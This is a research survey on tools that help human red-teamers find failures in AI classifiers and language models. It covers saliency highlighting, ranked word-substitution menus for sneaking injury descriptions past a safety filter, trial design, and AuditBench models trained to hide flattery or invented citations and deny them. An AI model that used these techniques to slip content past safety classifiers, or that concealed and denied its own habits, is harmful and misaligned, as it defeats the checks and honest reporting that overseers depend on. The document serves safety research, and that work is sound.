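# Software tools that help human adversaries find failures in AI models faster

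## Human adversaries, their tools and how their output is measured

A human adversary is a person who writes or edits inputs to make an AI model, called the target model, fail. Companies and research groups hire people or invite volunteers to do this because a model that does well on ordinary inputs can still fail badly on unusual ones, and developers want to find those failures before users do. People usually call this work red teaming when the aim is to test a product, and adversarial data collection when the aim is to gather training data.

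Finding failures by hand is slow. A person may try a dozen wordings before one seems to work, and some apparent failures turn out on a second reading not to be failures. Software can help by colouring the words that most affect the target model's output, suggesting replacement words, drafting an attack, or proposing batches of tests for the person to sort. Whether this help is worthwhile depends a good deal on what one counts. The useful unit is the break, an input that makes the target model fail in a way that a validator, a second person who did not write the input, confirms is a real failure.

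### The collection loop

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, describe a full cycle of this work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had trained a classifier to read three sentences of a story and a one-sentence continuation, and to flag any continuation in which a character was injured. The classifier filtered continuations written by a second model. Contractors then tried to get continuations with injuries past the filter.

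A contractor typed a passage into a web page, and the classifier returned a score for how likely the continuation was to contain an injury. If the score was high, the contractor reworded the passage and tried again, perhaps hinting at a wound instead of naming it. The page accepted the submission once the score fell below 0.05, provided the contractor still believed that the passage contained an injury. Labellers who did not know where the passage came from then judged whether it contained an injury, answering yes, no or unsure. Redwood added the labelled passages to the training data, retrained the classifier and had the contractors attack the new version. Retraining a model on its failures in this way is called adversarial training. The team also collected a separate set of passages to test the classifier.

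The contractors were looking for passages like one that beat the first version, in which a narrator insists that all is well, a companion says to look at the hand, and the last line reveals that the narrator has only one hand. No word in the continuation names an injury. The labellers' check also mattered, because they marked only 46 per cent of the 1,492 hand-written training passages as injurious, although contractors were supposed to submit only passages they believed were injurious.

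*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the same cycle into a public web platform. Its first tasks were question answering, sentiment analysis, hate speech detection and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). A visitor writes an example, immediately sees the target model's answer, and can note why the model might have gone wrong. Other people verify the examples that fooled the model. The results go into the next round of training and the next test set, and collection starts again against a stronger model.

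Where a program can tell whether an output is wrong, a program can usually run the search too, so using human adversaries needs a justification. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, studied a task close to that case. They asked 43 people to swap single words in film reviews until a sentiment classifier changed its prediction, while keeping the meaning intact. People changed the prediction on 49 per cent of the reviews, while TextFooler, a program that substitutes near-synonyms, changed it on 99 per cent. Independent readers judged that 93 per cent of the program's successes had kept the original sentiment, against 58 per cent of the human ones. People needed far fewer queries to the classifier, 10.9 on average where some programs needed thousands, but the case for hiring them for synonym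 swaps is weak.

No rule about synonyms guarantees the right answer for free text about injuries, so somebody has to read the passage. Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model to write the attacks. The problem was circular, because a model that could reliably detect their best classifier's errors could itself be used to build a better classifier. As a substitute for ground truth, they rewarded the model for passages on which two classifiers disagreed. Often the classifiers disagreed because one had wrongly flagged a harmless passage, and the passages lacked variety.

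The circularity is weaker than it looks, because a judge can be too slow or too expensive to run on every output in deployment and still be good enough to score attacks during testing. Fully automated red teaming now works much like this. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, object that the harm in an output often depends on who asked and what they will do with the answer, which a model judges unreliably. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, found similar doubts among some practitioners when they interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work close to it. Of the 15 in the main round of interviews, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, and interviewees complained that the tools were inaccurate and poorly suited to their needs. These complaints are about the tools the interviewees had encountered,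 so they do not settle what a better judge could do.

People are still needed where judgement is the scarce resource, and their success makes the job harder. Kiela and colleagues noted in 2021 that models were no longer easy to fool, with the verified error rate falling below one example in ten in the later rounds of one large collection effort. At Redwood, adversarial training raised the time that unaided contractors needed to find each failure from 20 minutes to 44, and at this point Redwood built tools. Ziegler and colleagues remark that most earlier projects had chosen tasks on which people could easily beat the model without tools.

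### Four kinds of assistance

Somebody with a failed attempt on the screen has several decisions to make, and the tools differ in which decision they take over.

Saliency highlighting helps a person decide where to edit by marking the words estimated to influence the target model's output most, but the person has to think of a replacement. A token-substitution suggester goes further by offering replacement words, ranked by how far each one moves the target model's score. (A token is the unit of text that a model processes, usually a word or part of one.) The person still has to reject replacements that spoil the sense or remove the failure they were trying to hide.

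A generative annotation assistant supplies the first draft. *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term for a tool that proposed questions about a passage of text, which crowd workers could accept, edit or reject. In a test-proposal loop, a model chooses what to test next. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) describes one built for people who write an AI application's instructions. A model proposes inputs that the current instructions may handle badly, and the person marks the bad responses and gives a reason. The model then produces three similar cases to test whether the reason holds more widely.

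As tools move from highlighting to proposing tests, the person invents less and judges more. Some systems combine several kinds of tool, which makes it hard to attribute a gain to any one of them. Redwood put highlighting and word suggestions into one interface, so its timed comparison of contractors with and without tools gives a single figure for their combined effect. Park and colleagues combined a generator of attack ideas, a detector that flagged possible failures and a third model that drafted the report.

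Researchers seldom count the display of a classifier's score as a tool, because it is built into the page, but it helps people find failures. Redwood's "unaided" contractors saw this score as they worked. Suppose a person tries two wordings and the target model catches both. Scores of 0.61 and 0.34 show the person which wording came closer and is worth building on, while a page that reports only that both were caught gives little indication. Many small improvements of this kind add up to a break. Dynabench also shows predicted probabilities. Mozes and colleagues gave feedback after every change and displayed saliency highlighting by default, so the people in their "human" condition had two tools.

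Redwood's comparison therefore measures what highlighting and suggestions add to a live score. They could add more or less to a bare page. This matters more now than it did in 2022, since a person attacking a chatbot normally sees a written reply and no score. In the trial by Park and colleagues, for example, unaided participants wrote messages to a shopping assistant and read its replies. Because "unaided" means different things in the two studies, their gains are not directly comparable.

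### Measures of output

Let H be the hours that the human adversaries worked, including the hours they spent on attempts that failed. Let N be the number of examples collected from them, and B the number of those examples that are breaks. Then:

- breaks per hour = B / H
- time per break, in minutes = 60 × H / B
- validated model error rate = B / N

The validated model error rate is thus the share of collected examples that are valid and that the target model gets wrong. It connects to the hourly figure in a simple way:

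breaks per hour = (N / H) × (B / N)

Output is the speed of collection multiplied by the error rate. A tool can raise one factor and lower the other, so neither is a sufficient measure on its own.

In a hypothetical example of how much the measures can differ, a group of human adversaries works for 8 hours without a tool and 8 hours with one.

| Invented figures | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
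| Hours worked | 8 | 8 |
| Submissions | 20 | 40 |
| Confirmed breaks | 16 | 24 |
| Submissions per hour | 2.5 | 5 |
| Validated model error rate | 80% | 60% |
| Breaks per hour | 2 | 3 |
| Time per break | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |

With the tool, the group found 50% more breaks in the same time. Its submissions doubled but its error rate also rose, so counting only submissions would overstate the benefit, and looking only at the error rate would suggest that the tool had made the work worse.

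Even this comparison slightly overstates the tool's benefit, because the extra submissions need checking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that validators spend six minutes on each submission. They then work 2 hours on the unaided batch and 4 on the assisted batch. Counting everyone's time, the unaided batch yields 16 breaks in 10 hours (1.6 an hour) and the assisted batch yields 24 in 12 hours (2.0 an hour), so the gain shrinks from a half to a quarter. Breaks per hour, as defined here, covers only the human adversaries' time, so a budget needs to include the validators' hours separately.

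Real figures show the same tension between speed and yield. Before adding any assistant, Bartolo and colleagues compared workers who only wrote questions with workers who also tried to beat a question-answering model. The second group was slightly slower, with a median of 61.5 seconds per question against 57.2. But its validated model error rate was 1.86 per cent against 0.63, so it took 81 minutes to find each validated error, against 192 for the first group. Dividing the second group's median time by its error rate would have given only about 55 minutes, probably because a tail of slow questions added to the total time but barely affected the median.

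An error rate of 1.86 per cent and the 80 per cent in the invented example could describe equally tough models, because N counts different things in each case. Bartolo and colleagues collected every question, whether or not it fooled the model. Redwood's page accepted a passage only after the classifier had scored it as safe, so failed wordings were never counted, and the share of passages that labellers confirmed reflects the contractors' judgement more than the classifier's strength. Error rates are comparable only between conditions that share the same submission rule and threshold. In its later evaluation Redwood required scores of roughly 0.002 instead of 0.05, so the times per break from that evaluation describe a harder task.

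### Rules for a fair trial

To learn whether a tool helps, researchers have to compare people who have it with people who do not, and keep everything else the same. They should decide at random who gets the tool and when. If people choose for themselves, the more motivated and skilled may choose the tool and make it look more effective than it is. Comparing one project phase with the next is no better, because other things can change between phases. Redwood's labellers marked 62 per cent of the tool-assisted training passages as injurious, compared with 46 per cent of the hand-written ones. This does not prove that the tools improved quality, because the tool-assisted round also came later, targeted a retrained classifier, and had contractors rewriting existing passages, and any of these changes could account for the gap.

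Each condition should also get equal time rather than an equal number of examples. *longhorns at DADC 2022* (2022) describes a contest that used equal counts. Each team submitted 100 questions, and the highest validated model error rate won. That is a reasonable way to find the team best at fooling the model, but it doesn't measure speed, because a team could spend a whole day on one question without lowering its score. Ziegler and colleagues give another reason for equal time, from a trial in which the same contractors attacked four versions of the classifier. People differ in which version they find hard. Under equal counts, a contractor who struggles with one version spends many extra hours on it, and those hours skew that version's average. Equal time avoids this because each contractor spends about the same number of hours on every version.

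Comparisons over equal time are only as reliable as the time measurements. Redwood's contractors clocked in and out, and the page clocked them out automatically after five minutes without activity. Participants in the study by Mozes and colleagues took 111 minutes on average for the main task, with a standard deviation of 120 minutes. Some of that spread must reflect real differences between people, but some may come from breaks.

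The average time per break should include time spent on abandoned attempts. If a person finds two breaks in 10 minutes each and gives up on two other attempts after 50 minutes each, averaging only the successful attempts gives 10 minutes per break, while dividing all the time by the number of breaks gives 60. A tool that led people to persist with hopeless cases would score very well on the first measure because it leaves out the wasted time, but poorly on the second. Redwood used the second measure, dividing the total time spent rewriting by the number of successful rewrites.

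Pay should be the same in both conditions, and it should reward what the trial measures. Bartolo and colleagues paid workers equally in all conditions and added a bonus for each question that validators confirmed had beaten the model. If they had paid a bonus for every submission, workers with an assistant could have earned it by accepting drafts unread. Flat fees, however, give workers a reason to hurry. Mozes and colleagues paid a fixed $12.40 for a job they expected to take under an hour, but the main task alone took nearly two hours on average. Under a fixed fee, a tool that makes hurrying easy may show a gain in speed that would disappear under hourly pay.

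Rules for excluding careless workers need similar attention. Bartolo and colleagues removed examples from workers whose validity rate fell below 80 per cent, and 1,559 of 1,931 workers contributed to the final datasets. Such exclusions protect the data but could make a comparison of tools misleading. If an assistant makes careless work more common, the exclusions will mostly affect the assisted group, leaving its best workers in the comparison. Reporting results before and after exclusions would reveal the problem.

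Separate validators probably change the numbers more than any other safeguard. In the study by Mozes and colleagues, the classifier's verdict flipped on 49 per cent of reviews, but only 58 per cent of those flips kept the review's sentiment, so the rate of real failures was nearer 28 per cent. Two trials from 2026 lack this check. In one, Park and colleagues gave 71 students 12 minutes with their system and 12 minutes without it. The students judged 11 of 248 unaided messages to have succeeded, and 51 of 310 assisted ones. That comes to 0.8 claimed failures an hour without the system and 3.6 with it. But in the assisted condition the students could see the detector's result when they made their judgements, and the detector flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 cases. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may reflect both better attacks and a change in how the students read the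 replies. Until experts who do not know the condition judge the conversations afresh, as Park and colleagues recommend, it is unclear how many of the claimed failures are real.

Lee and Kahng's 16 participants also judged failures themselves, marking 93 of 179 test inputs as failures with the test-proposal loop and 23 of 86 without it. Self-judgement is easier to defend here because each participant was writing a moderation policy for an online community, and a failure meant a response that departed from the participant's own intentions. A validator would need those intentions in writing to dispute a participant's judgement.

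Validators also disagree with each other, most often on adversarial passages. Two of Redwood's labellers gave different answers on 0.4 per cent of ordinary story passages and 10.2 per cent of adversarial ones, where a third person broke the tie. Part of the difference arose because contractors facing the stronger classifiers tended to submit passages with borderline injuries. Researchers should therefore decide in advance how to break ties, and should not tell validators which tool, if any, produced an example.

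People also improve with practice. If everyone works unaided first and assisted second, the tool's measured benefit includes the effect of an hour's experience. Researchers usually address this by varying the order. In the trial by Park and colleagues, 35 people began unaided and 36 began with assistance. Lee and Kahng balanced both the order and the subject matter, gave a tutorial on a third subject, and found no significant effect of order, although with 16 people they could easily have missed a moderate one. Redwood gave each contractor the classifier versions in a random order, one per day for 14 days, and did not tell contractors which version they faced. To help hide the version, it also rescaled the score so that the threshold always appeared as 0.05.

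Even when the order varies, a person who works with a tool first may learn tactics from it and use them later without it, which inflates the unaided results and hides part of the tool's effect. In the work of Park and colleagues, messages that people wrote themselves succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time when the system was on and 4.4 per cent when it was off, which hints at such learning. The detector may account for some of that gap, and Park and colleagues caution that the comparison does not isolate learning. Researchers can avoid carry-over by assigning each person to only one condition, as Bartolo and colleagues did, but they then need many more people.

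A confidence interval for breaks per hour will be too narrow if it treats every attempt as independent. Breaks from one person resemble each other in difficulty and style, so 50 breaks from five people carry less information than 50 breaks from 50 people. One sound method is to resample people, which means drawing a new group at random from the participants, allowing repeats, and recomputing breaks per hour for that group. After this has been done thousands of times, the middle 95 per cent of the results gives the interval.

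Successes were unevenly spread across the 71 people in the trial by Park and colleagues. Thirty-five had no success in either condition, 30 did better with assistance and six did worse. The unaided rate is based on only 11 successes, by at most 11 people. The main test rightly compared each person's results with and without assistance, and the difference in claimed success was still statistically significant (p = 0.00045). Small numbers of breaks make estimates imprecise even in careful work. Redwood's estimate of 44 minutes per break for unaided contractors has a 95 per cent interval from 31 to 67 minutes.

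## Highlighting the words that influence the target model

When a person's attempt fails, highlighting tools can estimate which words led the model to catch it. There are several ways to make this estimate, and the choice of method has a large effect on how many attacks succeed.

### How a tool computes a highlight

The most direct method is to remove a word and measure how the model's output changes. In their film-review study, Mozes and colleagues replaced each word in turn with a token outside the classifier's vocabulary, and coloured the word by how much the classifier's confidence changed. This needs only the target model's scores, but a 200-word review takes 200 extra queries, and the tool has to repeat them after every edit.

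Gradients give a cheaper approximation. A neural network first turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the gradient measures how fast the output changes as each of those numbers changes. Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, used this formula, in which f is the target model's score and v is the embedding of the word:

importance of the word = (∂f/∂v) · v

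The dot means that the tool multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The sum estimates how much the score would fall if the tool set the embedding to zero, which is roughly equivalent to removing the word. The tool can compute the gradients for all the words in a single backward pass through the network, but it needs access to the network's internal weights.

A gradient measures only how the output responds to small changes in the input, so it can miss a word's influence. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for any larger x. At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is zero and x appears to have no influence, although x is the only reason the output is 1. Similarly, gradient-based highlighting can miss a decisive word when the classifier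 is very confident.

Their remedy, called integrated gradients, starts from a blank baseline x′ and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the real input x:

importance of x = (x − x′) × (average gradient between x′ and x)

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 along the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the output. With many inputs, the importances always add up to the difference between the text's score and the baseline's score, so developers can check the calculation. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a baseline of all-zero embeddings. They found that 20 to 300 steps along the line usually bring the result within 5 per cent of the exact value, so each highlight needs that many gradient calculations instead of one.

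LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, works without access to the weights. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. The tool deletes random sets of words from the text, often thousands of times, and records the target model's score for each thinned-out version z. It then fits a linear model g, which predicts the score from the words that are present, by making this sum as small as possible:

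sum over all versions of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here the weight π(z) is larger for versions closer to the original text. The tool highlights the few words with the largest coefficients in g. Because the deletions are random, two runs on the same text can give different highlights. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists the sampling among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

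All of these explanations are local, meaning that each applies to one text, and a word that matters a great deal in one review may matter little in another. A global explanation identifies words that matter across many inputs, and can be produced by training a simple model to imitate the target. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, did this for a classifier that labels hotel reviews as genuine or fake. They downloaded about 13,700 additional reviews, recorded the classifier's label for each, and trained a linear model to predict those labels. The linear model matched 88.2 per cent of them.

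The imitation model has one coefficient for each word, which is the same in every review. A tool can use these coefficients to colour the words in the current text and to list the strongest words, including ones the person has not yet used. Once the imitation model is trained, neither use needs further queries to the target model. But a linear model adds up the coefficients of individual words, so it scores "not clean" as "not" plus "clean" and misses any effect the combination has on the target model.

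### An experiment with hotel reviews

Arora and colleagues then tested which of these highlights help people. They recruited 173 crowdworkers and assigned them at random to seven groups of about 25. The main target model was a classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The classifier labelled 89.8 per cent of reviews correctly. People manage only about 60 per cent on this task, so the participants had few useful intuitions of their own.

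Each participant guessed the classifier's prediction for a review, saw the actual prediction, and then had three minutes to edit the review until the prediction changed. They could reword the text and alter irrelevant details, such as changing "My husband and I" to "We", but they had to preserve the guest's experience of the hotel. The classifier's confidence updated as they typed. Every group except the controls saw highlights on the 20 training reviews, and no one saw highlights on the 10 test reviews. One test review followed every two training reviews, so that participants did not have to remember what they had learned for long. Participants earned $20, plus 20 cents for each prediction they flipped and 10 cents for each correct guess.

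The table gives the share of BERT's verdicts that each group flipped, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Help in the training phase | Highlights on screen | Highlights removed |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 15.0% (11.6 to 18.8) | 12.4% (7.6 to 18.1) |
| LIME | 14.4% (10.5 to 19.5) | 7.7% (4.4 to 11.3) |
| Integrated gradients | 23.6% (19.4 to 28.0) | 13.6% (8.2 to 19.3) |
| Imitation-model coefficients | 32.2% (27.1 to 37.3) | 21.3% (15.7 to 27.4) |
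| Coefficients plus global cue words | 40.6% (32.0 to 49.6) | 31.6% (23.2 to 40.8) |

The global cue words, listed beside the highlighted review, were the 20 words that the imitation model associated most strongly with each verdict.

While the highlights were on screen, the imitation model's coefficients roughly doubled the number of flips, integrated gradients gave a smaller gain, and LIME gave none. Arora and colleagues estimated the gain from integrated gradients at 8.8 percentage points, with an interval from 0.6 to 16.9, so the true benefit could be slight.

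Most of the benefit disappeared when the highlights were removed. People who had practised with integrated gradients flipped about as many test reviews as people who had never seen a highlight. The group that had seen coefficients alone was 7.3 points ahead of the controls, but the interval (−0.8 to 15.4) includes zero. Only the group with the cue words kept a clear lead over the controls, of 18.7 points (10.8 to 26.6).

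The other two groups attacked a simple linear classifier, and their results suggest that people learned mostly from the printed list. A linear classifier's coefficients describe exactly how it works. While highlights based on these coefficients were on screen, people flipped 36.7 per cent of verdicts, against 8.2 per cent for the controls. After the highlights were removed, the figures were 16.0 and 15.0 per cent. People therefore learned little about flipping verdicts from seeing even perfectly accurate highlights one review at a time. A list is easier to remember, and online workers could also have copied it down. About 18 per cent of the words that the cue-word group inserted in the test phase came from the list. Highlighting can't help with insertions, because it only colours words that are already there. However, no group saw the list without the highlights, so its separate effect is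 uncertain.

People seem to have learned only a handful of tricks. No group became reliably better than the controls at guessing the classifier's output, and accuracy stayed between 55 and 61 per cent in all the BERT groups. A human adversary can apparently exploit a few associations without being able to predict what the target model will do.

These results suggest that a team attacking a classifier should build the imitation model and its word list first, provided that a simple model can imitate the target well. The team should retrain the imitation model whenever it retrains the target, since adversarial training may weaken the associations on the list. Integrated gradients are worth having if the tool stays on screen throughout the work. Whether people learn from the highlights matters mainly if they will later attack without the tool.

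Highlights may help less with tasks where people already understand the subject, such as hiding an injury in a story. Arora and colleagues counted flips per review but did not report breaks per hour. They inspected the edits themselves and rejected those that broke the rules, but did not use independent validators. Their statistical model accounted for differences between the sets of reviews that people saw but not for differences between individuals, so the intervals may be too narrow.

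LIME's failure is harder to explain, because people did tend to edit the words it highlighted. In the LIME group, 67 per cent of first substitutions were made to the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, compared with 51 per cent for integrated gradients and 47 per cent for the imitation model. But the LIME group's edits lowered the classifier's confidence less. The fact that people edit highlighted words is therefore not evidence that the highlighting helps them.

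People are also poor at noticing bad highlights. In *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, Rahimi and Jain (2022) showed 56 people ten product and restaurant reviews, each with a sentiment classifier's verdict. Five reviews had highlights on the five words ranked highest by a gradient-based method, and the other five had highlights on random words outside the top five. On average, people accepted 4.0 of the five real explanations and 2.6 of the five random ones. Rahimi and Jain suspect that once people know the verdict, they invent a connection between it and the highlighted words. A developer who picks a highlighting method because its output looks sensible could easily make the same mistake.

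### Trivia writers against a question-answering system

The best-known use of highlighting by human adversaries comes from Quizbowl, an American quiz competition in which a moderator reads out a paragraph of clues, ordered from hard to easy, and the first player to recognise the answer interrupts. Wallace and colleagues asked members of the Quizbowl community to write questions that people could answer but computers could not, or could answer only late in the paragraph.

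As the author typed, the interface showed the target model's top five guesses and marked where it first got the right answer. It also highlighted the words that contributed most to the guess. In one example, an author writing about Johannes Brahms mentions Karl Ferdinand Pohl, and the model identifies Brahms at once. The author realises that Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page, so describes Pohl as the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein instead. The model now guesses Chopin. Later, the phrase "Variations on a Theme" leads the model back to Brahms, and the author switches to the German title.

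In this way 115 writers produced 1,213 questions, 807 of them against a search-based system and 406 against a neural network. To check that the questions were fair, Wallace and colleagues had Quizbowl players answer 60 of them mixed with 60 ordinary championship questions. The players got 89.7 per cent of the adversarial questions right and 84.2 per cent of the ordinary ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the accuracy of a third model, which the writers had never seen, fell from 54.1 per cent on ordinary questions to 32.4 per cent on questions from the first round of writing.

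Live matches gave similar results. Studio Ousia's Quizbowl system, the strongest at the time, had beaten a team of expert players 475 to 200 on ordinary questions, but it lost to a comparable team 300 to 30 on 40 adversarial questions. At a second event, seven human teams, some of them high-school players, beat computer opponents in every match, on more than 400 questions written against the neural network.

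How much of this was due to the highlighting is unknown, because Wallace and colleagues describe no group that worked without it. They compare adversarial questions with ordinary ones, which measures the combined effect of the instruction to fool a computer, the live guesses, the marker for the first correct answer and the highlights. They also set no time limit and did not report the hours spent, so breaks per hour cannot be calculated.

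The edit logs show that highlights helped in some cases and failed in others. One author was writing about conic sections, and the interface highlighted "ellipse" and "parabola". The author replaced the phrase containing them, and the search-based system incorrectly answered "sphere". Another author, working against the neural network, repeatedly edited the highlighted words without fooling it and gave up. The search-based system may have been easier to explain because its highlights showed actual matches with stored text, while the network's highlights were gradient estimates. When Wallace and colleagues interviewed authors, several agreed that the most useful feature was learning which "stock" clues the model already recognized. A live guess can reveal these clues without highlighting, since the model answers as soon as one appears.

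Later trivia projects have not separated the effect of highlighting from other effects. Liu (2024), in *A novel interface for adversarial trivia question-writing*, added tools that flag similar past questions and suggest underrepresented countries, but tested the interface only by writing ten questions himself. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) collected 399 questions in a writing contest and compared the resulting dataset with other datasets, which tests the whole process at once. Redwood's interface also included highlighting, but Redwood never tested it separately.

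*Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) re-examined the film-review data to see whether people had used the highlights, which appeared unless participants switched them off. Reviews in which people replaced more salient words were somewhat more likely to flip the classifier's prediction (a correlation of 0.26), but people showed almost no tendency to replace the most salient words first (−0.05). Neither figure shows that highlighting helped. A salient word is by definition one whose removal changes the classifier's output, so replacing such words would tend to work even without highlighting, and the researchers could not tell whether people had looked at the highlights.

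### Highlights for current language models

A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no trial that isolates the effect of highlighting, or of any other interpretability tool, on people looking for failures in a current language model, though one may exist. The recent work it found is about whether the tools can be built for these models, whether their highlights are accurate, and whether automated attackers benefit from similar information.

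Highlighting influential words is harder for a chatbot than for a classifier, because a chatbot produces a whole reply and the tool needs a single number to explain. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) choose a wrong word in the reply and a correct alternative, then trace the difference between the model's scores for the two back to the words of the prompt. They found this informative for some failures on standard benchmarks but not for all. The method also requires a person who already knows the right answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that gradients take significant extra computation and memory in language models. Attention weights are a substitute that takes little extra computation, because the model already calculates them as it draws on earlier words. However, the same paper cites evidence that they are accurate for some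 models and highly inaccurate for others.

Developers are still building highlighting tools. *CafGa* (2025) lets users choose whether to score single words or larger pieces of text, and plots how the model's prediction changes as the tool removes the pieces in order of importance. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents a heatmap based on gradients, integrated gradients or word removal, and has a second model describe the pattern in prose. People may well like the prose, since *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) found that participants in a fake-review task rated written explanations above word highlighting on all six qualities measured. But a high rating does not mean that an explanation helps, and the LIME group in the hotel study readily acted on explanations that did not help them.

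Highlights can miss the right answer even when it is in the prompt. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) examined cases in which a model had copied its answer from the supplied text but none of the five most highlighted tokens matched that answer. In a sample of 50 such cases from each of four datasets, the highlights often fell on common words, descriptions near the answer or the wording of the question. The sample contained only failures, so it does not show how frequent they are. When such a failure occurs, a human adversary spends time rewording text that played no part in the output.

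Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, came closer to testing whether influential words lead to new failures. To avoid having to explain a whole reply, they had a classifier label each one, for example as toxic or harmless. Because the same prompt can produce different replies, they generated 10 or 100 replies to each prompt and counted how many got the label. They then replaced words in the prompt with underscores and looked for the smallest sets of words whose masking brought the count below a threshold.

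The words' influence carried over to new prompts in one of two tests. In the first, researchers took 20 words that had often made a model write right-leaning news stories and picked 100 unused headlines rich in those words. The model's stories were right-leaning 49.8 per cent of the time, against 38.3 per cent for 100 random headlines. The second test was closer to red teaming. A language model wrote new prompts around five words drawn at random, either from the explanations or from the full text of prompts that had often led to toxic replies. Prompts using words from the explanations drew toxic replies 3.0 per cent of the time, against 2.3 per cent for those using words from the full text. This gap of 0.7 points could easily be chance, because there were 100 samples of each kind and results varied widely between samples. No people wrote attacks in either test, so any benefit to a human adversary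 is a guess.

The most careful recent comparison of tools also tested them without human users. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have a hidden bad habit, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the habit. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that read or altered the target model's internal state did less well. Some helped with some of the easier models, but two gave little benefit on any model, and one that was meant to make the model more honest cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

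None of the 13 sets included word highlighting, and a person might use such tools better or worse than the agent did. Still, the agent's difficulties resemble those of the crowdworkers. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that produced accurate evidence did not always improve the agent's results, because the agent used them too little, could not tell useful evidence from noise, or did not turn the evidence into a hypothesis. People who use highlights also have to judge whether a coloured word matters.

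## Suggesting word substitutions ranked by the target model's score

Redwood's contractors needed more than highlighting to replace telltale words. Surge AI, the labelling company that supplied some of the contractors, reports that obvious replacements such as euphemisms, simple abstractions and double negatives failed against the classifier. Redwood therefore added a menu of ranked replacements to its web page.

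### What the classifier had to catch

Redwood wanted a filter that would block every description of an injury, however indirect. A continuation counted as injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an injury already mentioned was worse than the reader would have expected. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted.

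This definition covers a lot of text without violent words. In one test passage, a character reflects that she will not die forgotten, then sighs and adds, "Not like Alex." Ziegler and colleagues considered this a clear case because it reveals that Alex has died. Three of the four versions of the classifier they tested missed it.

Because the definition is so broad, a contractor can attack the model by starting with a passage that plainly describes an injury and replacing the words that reveal it until the injury is only implied.

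### How the menu works

The page started contractors with a passage describing an injury. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022), the project's lead explained that this spared them some of the creative work of writing a passage from scratch. In the published screenshot, two scouts knock Blackbeard to the ground, he loses his sword, and a man tries to slash a boy. The classifier's score is 0.68. An open menu offers words including "blade", "scythe", "machete", "mace", "hammer" and "spear".

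Let x be the passage and f(x) the classifier's score, between 0 and 1. The procedure is then:

1. The contractor clicks a word to replace it, or clicks between two words to insert one. Yellow highlighting gives a rough guide to which words matter.
2. The tool leaves a blank at that point and runs a masked language model, which is a model trained to fill in missing words. This produces k plausible candidates.
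3. The tool puts each candidate into the passage in turn and runs the classifier on the result, which gives k new scores.
4. The tool sorts the candidates from the lowest score to the highest and displays them.
5. The contractor chooses a word that lowers the score and leaves the injury in place, or ignores the menu and types an edit.
6. If f(x) is now below the threshold, the contractor can submit the passage. Otherwise the contractor goes back to step 1.

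The aim is to make f(x) as small as possible while keeping c(x) = 1, where c(x) is 1 if a careful reader would find an injury in the passage and 0 if not. A computer can calculate f in a fraction of a second, but in this procedure only the person checks c.

Computer scientists call this kind of procedure a greedy search, because it takes the best available step each time without checking whether a worse one would lead to a better result later. It can miss a pair of changes that work only together. Testing every pair would take far more computation. If a passage has 80 words and each has 50 candidates, there are 4,000 ways to replace one word but about 7.9 million ways to replace two. A person can partly make up for this limitation by choosing an odd-looking word and then adjusting the rest of the sentence to suit it.

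Each click costs one run of the masked language model and k runs of the classifier:

cost per click = cost of the masked model + k × cost of the classifier

A common rule of thumb is that a classifier needs two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Redwood's classifier had 304 million parameters and read passages of up to 256 tokens, so scoring one candidate took at most about 156 billion operations. Scoring 50 candidates (an assumed number) would take at most about 7.8 trillion. A graphics chip that sustains 100 trillion operations a second would finish in less than a tenth of a second, so the menu can appear almost as soon as the contractor clicks.

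### Why a person makes the choice

Researchers had already automated almost all of this. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) describes a program that finds the words that matter most to a classifier, uses a masked language model to propose replacements, and tries them one by one. Querying the target model takes most of the program's time. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, which also relies on the target model's probability scores. Other programs use genetic search, which keeps a population of altered texts and combines the most successful ones. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) reports that one genetic method averaged 6,493 queries per film review, which the paper's modifications reduced to 212.

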